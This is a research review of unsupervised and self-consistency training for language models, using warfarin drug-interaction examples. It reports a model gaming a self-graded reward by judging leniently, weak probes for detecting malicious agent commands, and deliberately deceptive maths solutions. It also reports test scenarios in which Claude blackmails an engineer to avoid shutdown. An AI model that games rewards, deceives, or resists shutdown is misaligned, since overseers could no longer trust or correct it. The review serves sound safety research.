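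On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, with eight replies per question, the method raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A trained model judged truthfulness. It was about 90% to 95% accurate in earlier tests, so the smaller gain is less certain. On mathematics problems, where votes can be counted directly, the method's selection matched the majority answer more often than the correct answer. With 16 replies in the prompt, the selection became less reliable and accuracy on GSM8K fell.

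The most consistent reply is not always the best one. When the researchers summarised government reports, asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised the overlap with an expert's summary from 40.2 to 42.4 on a standard measure of shared words. This matters for safety because so much harm comes from omissions. If nine of ten replies to the patient omit the paracetamol limit, the most consistent reply will probably be one of those nine.

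Later methods compare replies without asking the model to read them all at once. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) train special tokens that summarise each reply as a set of numbers, then choose the reply whose summary is most similar to the others. On average, this beat universal self-consistency on both short and long answers. Developers who care about one point, such as ibuprofen, could also sort the replies with a matching rule and count the replies in each category.

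### Training on the majority answer

Developers can also train a model to give its majority answer without a vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers.

For each question, the model writes 64 replies, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A reply earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The researchers repeat the vote during training, so the pseudo-labels can improve as the model does.

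The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems. It fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The average gain over four benchmarks was 23.8 points for this model and 8.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish and present an answer. Before training, a smaller version of the mathematics model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. Because these rates were so similar, the mathematics probably wasn't the only thing causing it to fail. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and shortened its replies to them by 73%.

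The method worked even when most pseudo-labels were wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain this as a "lucky hit". Suppose 4 of 64 replies give the right answer, 10 give the same wrong answer, and the other 50 give various other wrong answers. The pseudo-label is wrong, but those 50 replies still correctly receive a reward of zero, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

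Lucky hits cannot happen on a yes/no question. If most of the 64 replies wrongly say that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, every "yes" earns a reward and every "no" earns nothing, so all 64 rewards are wrong. Free-text advice has a similar problem once a matching rule sorts it into two or three categories. The strongest results for majority training come from mathematics, where wrong answers vary enough to protect the model, which is usually not true of safety questions.

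### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Repeated training on majority answers magnifies the effect of a single vote. If each round of training makes a model as likely to answer a yes/no question correctly as a majority vote of five of its earlier replies, a model that starts at 60% goes to 68%, 81%, 95% and then 99.9%. One that starts at 40% goes to 32%, 19%, 5% and then 0.1%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

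A model can also learn to agree with itself in a way that has nothing to do with the question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers and compared it with a version trained on true answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, both versions reached about the same peak accuracy. On a third, harder set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

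*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 g of water. The model correctly worked out 68.4 g but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 as its final answer to a physics problem. All of its sampled replies ended in 0, so each earned the full reward.

Shafayat and colleagues found that developers can keep the peak performance by stopping training early, and that a small set of labelled problems is enough to choose when to stop. Developers can't use the reward for this, because it is highest after the collapse.

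According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), making replies more random changes how fast a model settles on its majority answer but not whether it does. A bonus for rare answers can prevent this collapse if developers add it at the right point in the calculation. But the paper proves that encouraging variety in a way that treats all answers alike cannot overturn a wrong majority. It can only keep the right answer among the samples, where a verifier could still find it.

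Researchers disagree about how serious the limit is. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, and all of them eventually failed whatever the settings. It still recommends them for drawing out what a model has already learned. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority rewards can replace verification, focusing on whether their errors share a component across a batch of questions. Scattered errors tend to cancel in training, but shared errors accumulate, and a model that has learned too little about naproxen would make shared errors.

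Pooling votes across prompts is closer to agreement between formats. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase each question, then took one majority vote over replies to all the versions. With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.5% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, compared with 54.0% after ordinary majority training. The method also trains on each rephrased question separately, so the pooled vote may not account for the whole gain. Every version asked for the same kind of short answer, and the model's own majority answer guided the rephrasing.

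### Letting the model grade its open-ended replies

When replies are too varied for a vote, the model can judge them instead. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied this for instructions with several requirements. A language model turns each instruction into a checklist of K yes/no questions, and a judge answers each one about a reply. The reward is the share of requirements that the judge considers met:

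Reward = (1/K) Σ verdictₖ, where each verdict is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"

With a separate judge, training on these rewards improved scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, by up to 11.1 points. When the same model wrote and judged the replies, with no further safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The model could increase its reward by judging more leniently, and the results are consistent with a collapse into saying "yes" to almost everything. Li and colleagues' simplest consistency test had the same loophole, but here training led the model to exploit it.

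Dash and colleagues stabilised the training by penalising the judge for approving too many items and by also teaching it from labelled examples, so this remedy again included some checked labels. A checklist for medical advice would also need a change to the reward, because a reply that meets four of five requirements but recommends naproxen to a patient on warfarin earns 0.8, even though that recommendation makes the whole reply unsafe.

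*ConsistRM* (2026) uses a judge's agreement with itself to train that judge. The judge compares the same two replies several times, and its preferred choice is combined with its choices from earlier rounds to form the pseudo-label for further training. This can make verdicts steadier, but a judge that always prefers polite advice would also agree with itself.

### Looking for truth inside the model

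Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for agreement in a model's internal activations instead of its written answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), hoping to find what a model represents as true even when its replies differ.

The method turns each yes/no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". A probe reads the activations for each statement and outputs a probability, p, that the statement is true. Training minimises the average of this loss:

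L = [ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + min( p(x⁺), p(x⁻) )²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero, because otherwise a probe could make the first term zero by giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

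As with other measures of agreement, developers need a few labelled questions to tell which direction means "true". The harder problem is that many properties besides truth have opposites.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). Take any property of a question that is either present or absent, and let h be 1 when it is present and 0 when it is not. Now define a probe by:

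p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

Both terms of the loss are zero for every question. If h records whether the question mentions naproxen, the probe achieves zero loss by answering "yes" to every question about naproxen and "no" to every other question. The proof does not show that a simple probe would find such a property in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added a randomly chosen irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to prompts about film reviews. Probes trained with CCS often learned to detect which word was added instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tended to follow it.

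A patient's message can also contain opinions. If patients often write that ibuprofen has always been fine for them, a probe trained on the model's reading of those messages could learn to detect the patient's view instead of the model's knowledge of the drug.

### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use internal coherence maximization (ICM) to look for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. This requires more than agreement between a statement and its opposite. They work with pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained as assistants.

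Suppose the examples are claims about drug pairs. The prompt shows the model all the claims but one with their current labels, then asks for the label of the remaining claim. If the labels consistently separate true claims from false ones, the model should recognise the pattern and predict the missing label with confidence. The score for a whole set of labels, D, is:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

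Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the I(D) term, the model could label every claim "true", which would make the labels very easy to predict.

Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

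1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks over time.
5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

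Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the final labels. The table shows accuracy on new examples. The Llama models used had 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the others.

| Task | Training on existing labels | Training on ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
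| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The existing labels were benchmark answers for the first two tasks and single human judgements for Alpaca. The CCS figures are on the high side because the researchers used the true labels to choose the best layer and direction.

ICM can find only concepts that the model already treats as important. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a set of paired poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the examples indicated this preference. ICM could miss a hospital's own rule about which patients may take ibuprofen for the same reason.

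In one experiment involving open-ended replies, the researchers used ICM labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A second reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored this assistant about the same on average as one trained from production-quality human labels, higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code. The result shows that self-generated labels can train a competitive assistant, but the safety advantage depends on the second reward model's scores.

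### Simpler methods and moral questions

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported on the forum LessWrong that much simpler methods do almost as well. In their main alternative, bootstrapping, a model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt for the next round, and the process repeats. They also tried training on the model's first guesses after resolving contradictions, for example by marking only the most confident of several conflicting answers as true. On Alpaca and GSM8K, this alone nearly matched training on true labels, though it fell short on TruthfulQA.

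On Alpaca, prompting with one randomly labeled example came within a point of prompting with several correctly labeled ones, probably because an example shows the model what the task is. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method got correct labels by searching for coherent ones.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. Although Wen and colleagues had confirmed the settings, label accuracy on Alpaca reached about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. They therefore used the original ICM figures, which came from a slightly different prompt, to compare final accuracy.

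The TruthfulQA results have another weakness. The consistency check used information about which answers to a question had the same correct label, though not what that label was. If one answer was obviously false, the check could show that several less obvious ones were false too. Some of the success on that benchmark may therefore come from information in the answer key.

More data widened the gap between training on true labels and training on the model's own. With the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets, which are over ten times larger, training on true labels gained about 10 points. The simple methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. The researchers did not run ICM on the larger sets. They caution that these tasks have balanced labels and no misleading feature more prominent than the truth.

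Safety often involves moral judgement, where even experts may not agree on the right answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral questions with four open models. On a sample from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgements, ICM labels matched people's at least 81% of the time for every model.

The results varied with the kind of judgement. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense questions, such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. On utilitarian questions, which ask for the more pleasant of two situations, its accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%, though the larger Llama reached 82%.

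A third test used statements that people with various identities have, or should have, a particular human right. ICM's error rate was 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the untrained base models and 9.9% for their chat versions. But the test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so a model that answered "true" to everything would make no errors. ICM can drift towards giving every example the same label, and a fair test would need false statements to rule that out.

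All three tests asked for true/false labels, so they did not measure whether the models would give better moral advice in free text. Performance could differ between these two formats, as it does between multiple-choice and open-ended replies.

### Coherence as a short description

Why should labels that fit together be true at all? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision comes from pretraining. A pretrained model has learned patterns from a vast amount of text, and a set of answers is coherent if those patterns make it probable as a whole. They define the coherence of a set of answers, π, as:

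χ(π) = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

By the chain rule of probability, this sum is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. Its negative, −χ, is roughly the number of bits needed to record the answers using a code based on the model, so coherent answers need fewer bits. ICM's score is similar, but it uses the probability of each label given all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

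Suppose a model answers whether ibuprofen and naproxen are each safe with warfarin, and gives the possible pairs these probabilities:

| Ibuprofen | Naproxen | Joint probability | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.45 | 1.15 bits |
| Safe | Safe | 0.35 | 1.51 bits |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.10 | 3.32 bits |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.10 | 3.32 bits |

Coherence is much higher when the two drugs are treated alike, which would correct a model that was right about ibuprofen but wrong about naproxen. But it is only slightly higher when both answers are right than when both are wrong. If the training texts mentioned the drugs' benefits more often than their interaction with warfarin, the wrong pair could score higher, and the method would choose the dangerous answers.

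The paper's formal results concern learning from some labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. A learner chooses the answers with the highest accuracy on N labelled examples, minus a penalty for long descriptions:

Penalty = √( ( −2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ) ) / 2N )

Here P is the prior (the probabilities the learner starts with), and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The main theorem is that a lower limit on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available.

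That last step is an assumption, and it could be wrong for subjects the training texts cover badly. The definition of coherence also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't affect their joint probability, which is only approximately true of language models.

The theorem also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the description length, so the allowed failure probability δ must be extremely small. The guarantee is therefore weak unless labels are plentiful. Suppose the answers take 100 bits to describe and log₂(1/δ) is 1,000. With 1,000 labelled examples, the lower limit on accuracy falls below zero and guarantees nothing. With 20,000, it is still roughly 30 percentage points below the average accuracy of the true answer-generating process.

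Methods such as ICM optimise coherence without the labelled examples that the theorem uses. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretrained model already encodes enough labelled data to make the two approaches equivalent under certain conditions, and they support this with an informal argument.

Their experiments are small. In one, Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly answered sets of 100 GSM8K questions, using some of its earlier answers as examples in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but developers would need labels to identify that round. On new questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

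Another experiment used a very small model to judge mathematics solutions by GPT-5, some honest and others deliberately wrong but convincing. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it judged solutions one at a time, but the honest ones gained more probability when it saw them alongside solutions to related problems. This is encouraging for checking answers that a judge can't fully understand, but GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, and a model trained to deceive might produce more coherent ones.

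No experiment compared coherence with other penalties, such as consistency regularization, using the same amount of computation. The researchers call this comparison the most important test still to run.

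## Combining checked labels with agreement on unlabelled prompts

Developers who have correct answers for some prompts can train a model on those answers and train it to agree with itself on the other prompts. Adding this agreement training has sometimes improved results by a few percentage points over checked labels alone, but it seems to have made them worse in one test of detecting malicious commands. Several of the experiments below cover part of the path from checked safety labels to safer free-text replies, but none covers all of it.

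### What the two losses can rule out

Suppose developers have n yes/no questions with known answers and m patients' messages without them. The model can answer each message in free text and can also answer a yes/no question about the drug involved. The combined loss has the same form as in consistency regularization:

L = (1/n) Σ −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ · (1/m) Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²

Here xᵢ is a checked question and yᵢ is its correct answer. For message j, pⱼ is the probability that the model advises against the drug in yes/no format, and qⱼ is the probability that a matching rule classifies the model's free-text reply as "avoid". As before, λ is the weight given to agreement.

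The table shows how four models would fare if the checked questions covered only ibuprofen and the unlabelled messages covered only naproxen.

| Behaviour of the model | Loss on checked questions | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against both drugs in both formats | Low | Low |
| Calls both drugs safe in both formats | High | Low |
| Calls both drugs unsafe in yes/no format but recommends naproxen to patients | Low | High |
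| Calls ibuprofen unsafe and naproxen safe in both formats | Low | Low |

The checked questions penalise a model for calling everything safe, and the agreement loss penalises it for giving inconsistent answers. Neither penalises a model that is right about ibuprofen and consistently wrong about naproxen. Whether training prevents this depends on what the model learns about naproxen from examples about ibuprofen.

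The checked questions prevent a collapse into constant answers only if λ is small enough. Suppose "safe" is correct for half of them. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% on every prompt has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on the checked questions and an agreement loss of zero. A useful model might have a loss of 0.20 on the checked questions and an agreement loss of 0.10, for a total of 0.20 + 0.10λ. Once λ exceeds about 4.9, the model that always gives 50% has the lower total loss.

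### Checked rewards and majority votes

The same combination works in reinforcement learning. A reply to a labelled question earns a reward if it matches the answer key, and a reply to an unlabelled question earns one if it matches the majority of the model's answers or the model is confident in it. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several mixtures by training a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and averaging its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

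| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 without answers (best method) | 38.3% |
| 1,000 with answers | 39.4% |
| 1,000 with answers and 3,000 without, simply combined | 40.0% |
| 1,000 with answers and 3,000 without, using TraPO | 42.6% |

Training on 1,000 problems labelled with checked answers worked better than training on 45,000 unlabelled problems, and simply adding unlabelled problems to the 1,000 gained only 0.6 points. TraPO did better by choosing which unlabelled problems to train on. It records how the share of correct replies to each labelled problem changes during training. For each unlabelled problem, it records the share of replies that match the majority answer. After a first phase with labelled problems only, it trains on the unlabelled problems whose share changes most like the labelled average. A model trained this way on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled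 problems beat one trained on all 45,000 with labels.

This selection could still include a mistake the model makes consistently. If the share of replies wrongly calling naproxen safe rose from 60% to 90% during training, the curve would look like that of a labelled question on which the model was improving. Yang and colleagues tested only questions with short, definite answers, so their results don't show how often this would happen with medical advice.

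*DecomposeRL* (2026) applies a similar split to checking claims against a document, using correct labels for some claims and majority votes for the others. The argument is that a model's majority verdict is usually right when the document shows whether the claim is true. This approach would suit a yes/no question that comes with a page of guidance on the drug. FLORA, the method for aligning a model's writing with its own judgements, also trains on correct labels where they exist.

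### Easy labels and hard unlabelled items

The most direct test of the combined loss is in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026). They asked how to find out what a model treats as true on tasks too hard for people to label. Their easy set contained labelled comparisons between two numbers. Their hard sets contained mathematics solutions, political claims, online comments and computer commands, and the training methods could not use their labels.

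They trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 by minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

L = supervised loss on the easy set + λ · agreement loss on the hard set

The agreement loss came from contrast-consistent search and is low when a probe gives confident and opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. The researchers hoped that agreement would pick out the concepts that matter in the hard data, and that the easy labels would exclude concepts other than truth. They also tried a second combination, which uses many directions of variation in the activations and gives more weight to those that work well on the easy labels. For comparison, they tested probes trained on each loss alone and several ways of prompting the model.

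They then made the hard data more realistic in three ways. First, they added features that could distract from the truth. Each mathematics problem came with one right and one wrong solution, and the prompt attributed one of them, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. For most methods, adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2.

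Distractions already in the data caused more trouble. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the verdicts of nearly every method, including the probe trained on both losses, matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were weighted groups of directions, including the groups weighted by easy labels. When the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, both kinds of combination tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

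The second change made unsafe examples rare, as they usually are in safety work. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands that GPT-4o mini had written, either while only doing an assigned task or while also trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe examples.

The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. A probe trained only on the number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

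Detectors with these AUROCs miss many attacks. If a detector's scores for safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and developers accept false alarms on 5% of safe sequences, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 catches about 48% of malicious sequences. At 0.75 it catches about 25%, and at 0.67 about 15%.

The probe trained on both losses also learned from the unbalanced data. On the larger model, adding the agreement loss therefore seems to have lowered performance by at least 0.12 compared with using the easy labels alone. The LessWrong summary *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* gives a likely reason. Before training, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each one's activation, and does the same for the "no" statements, which should remove the difference between the two words. But if nearly every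 sequence is safe, nearly every statement that a sequence is suspicious is false, and the subtraction can also remove the signs that these statements are false.

That explanation is incomplete. In the mathematics data, probes trained only on wrong solutions did at least as well as those trained on a balanced set, but probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse. Scores on the commands were also low with balanced training data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to distracting features such as length. Which model wrote the commands was another possible clue to the label, since a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

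For the third test, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method should give opinions scores near the middle. The researchers measured this with:

Relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

Mathematics solutions and opinions have equal weight here. Relative confidence is 50% when a method scores opinions the same way as mathematics, and approaches 100% when the opinions cluster at the average mathematics score. Some methods ranked mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the methods that lacked labels for the hard set reached 60% relative confidence. One prompting method marked every liberal opinion as correct. Whether pain relief is worth a small risk of bleeding is a question similar to these opinion items, and a method that forces a label onto it will produce false certainty.

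Canavan and colleagues conclude that combining easy labels with agreement sometimes beats the alternatives but only partly makes up for these problems. They studied prompts and probes, not fine-tuning, and every verdict was true/false or yes/no. Their results show that carrying labels to new topics and harder questions is difficult even when the format stays the same.

### Training on choices to improve free text

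Reinforcement learning can cross that gap without an agreement loss. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) started with about 20,000 prompts from existing datasets, each with one reply marked as preferred and one as rejected. They showed a model the prompt and both replies in random order, and asked which was better. The model reasoned and then gave a letter, which a program checked:

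Choice reward = 1 if the model picks the preferred reply, 0 otherwise

Training on choices alone made the model's replies much shorter. The researchers therefore also had the model reply to open-ended prompts, about 5% of a collection of 20,000. A reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored these replies, and its score had a weight of 0.1 in the objective. This addition matters for safety because a short reply to a patient is more likely to leave out a warning.

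The researchers compared this method with ordinary training on the reward model's scores, using the same number of prompts and the same amount of computation. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following.

| Model | Before training | Reward model only | Mostly multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
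| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The first two models, which reason at length before replying, gained more than the third, which doesn't. For the first model, nearly half the advantage over the reward model came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. Its replies were about as long as those of the model trained on the reward model's scores, so the gain does not seem to come from a judge's preference for longer text.

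Zhang and colleagues also trained the first model on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. It scored only 33.8. This suggests that a model learns more from choosing between replies than from being pushed towards the preferred one. But the multiple-choice method also used the small open-ended set, and they did not test that set alone, so it is unclear how much that set contributed to the improvement.

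The "correct" option in these questions is whichever reply an earlier dataset marked as preferred. The program checks only whether the model chose that reply, not whether the preference was right. In one published example, the two replies give similar instructions for making herbal tea, and choosing between them is mostly a matter of taste. The model favours the first reply in its reasoning but gives the letter for the second as its final answer, and it is rewarded for that answer.

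Developers could build similar questions from a drug database. For example, they could pair a reply that recommends paracetamol with one that recommends naproxen and look up the correct choice. The label would have a firmer basis than a preference, but it would cover only the points in the database. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their training made replies safer.

Other evidence suggests that training on checkable questions helps more with open-ended ones when the checkable format is closer to writing an answer. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) turned hard open-ended problems with known answers into easier formats, then fine-tuned a model on its own correct solutions. The model's accuracy on the original open-ended problems was 11.1% after training on questions with four options, 15.5% with ten options and 18.9% with fill-in-the-blank questions.

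Training on multiple choice alone can also fail to transfer. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* describes experiments with the same questions in multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended form. Training the model GLM4-9B on all four formats raised the share of test questions it answered correctly in every format from 12.1% to 19.6%. Training on a similar number of multiple-choice questions mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy. Putting only about 30% of the training questions into all four formats often achieved most of the benefit, especially when the researchers chose the questions on which the model's accuracy varied most between formats.

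The options in that study were short facts, while those in Zhang and colleagues' study were whole replies, which may explain why choosing helped with writing in only one of them. The short-fact study also had correct answers for every format. It supports labelling some free text directly, which carried labels are supposed to avoid.

A real improvement in free text doesn't prove that the model transferred what it learned from correct labels. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that training a model on certain forms of question helped it answer new questions in those forms, even when the answers in the earlier training were wrong. The model had learned how to respond to the form of the question, and it learned the facts separately. Developers can check for this effect by training another copy of their model on deliberately wrong labels and comparing the two.

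### From easy questions to hard ones

Checked questions about safety are often easier than the messages that patients write. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters when both sets have correct answers. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones, after training on hard ones and with no training:

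Supervision gap recovered = (Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

If accuracy on hard questions is 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the model has recovered 80% of the gap. Llama 2 70B usually recovered between 70% and 100%. In most of the main experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt.

The recovery shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On university science questions, it was 74% with examples from US eighth grade (age 13 to 14) and 57% with examples from third grade (age 8 to 9).

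Easy data also had an advantage when hard questions were harder to label. In one experiment, the researchers mislabelled hard examples at twice the rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did. This supports carrying labels, because an answer key for drug pairs may contain fewer errors than experts' judgements of free text.

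Later work was less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argued that people are poor judges of what language models find hard. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of models, using:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The difficulty estimates had little relation to most human measures, such as school grade. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels and fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time. The models improved mainly on questions close in difficulty to their training questions. As the difference grew, the benefit shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning.

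The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A set of questions that people call hard may contain many that a model finds easy, which would make easy-to-hard training look more effective than it is. Hase and colleagues also used few training examples, which probably drew out what the model already knew without changing the model much. For drug advice, developers should measure difficulty by how often their own model fails, and include checked questions that it often gets wrong.

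### Correct examples that taught too little

Safety training can fail to generalize even when the training examples are correct and closely resemble the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied fictional scenarios in which an AI system can reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

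The researchers generated similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, according to a model judge. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new replies with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. Training on the best version of these replies reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

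Both sets of transcripts would have carried the same label, "did not misbehave", but they differed in the rest of the text. An agreement filter for drug advice could likewise keep both a reply that happens not to mention ibuprofen and one that explains why ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. If Anthropic's result extends to medical advice, the second reply would be the better training example.

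Training on scenarios like the test also did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, so it improved the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere. Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered misbehaviour on the original tests as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had, and the resulting model also did better in the audit.

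The rate of misbehaviour depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full process. The experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and the researchers caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

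These results support including explanations in the training data, but they don't separate the effect of explaining reasons from other improvements in the replies. The experiments also used no answer key or agreement loss. The assistant wrote free text in training, then had to act on its own in the tests.

### The experiment that is still missing

The studies change different things between training and testing, and only two of them use an agreement signal on unlabelled items.

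| Study | Change between training and testing | Agreement on unlabelled items | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canavan and colleagues | Difficulty and topic | Yes | Detecting malicious commands |
| Yang and colleagues | Some new topics | Yes | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Format, from choices to free text | No | None |
| *Cog-DRIFT* | Format, from easier formats to open-ended | No | None |
| Hase and colleagues | Difficulty | No | None |
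| Kutasov and colleagues | Situation, from giving advice to acting | No | Misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas |

None of these studies combines all three steps of training a model on checked safety answers, using agreement to extend them to free text, and then measuring whether new replies are safer. Good results on separate steps do not guarantee that the steps work together. For example, a method might work in a new format on familiar drugs but fail when the drug is also new.

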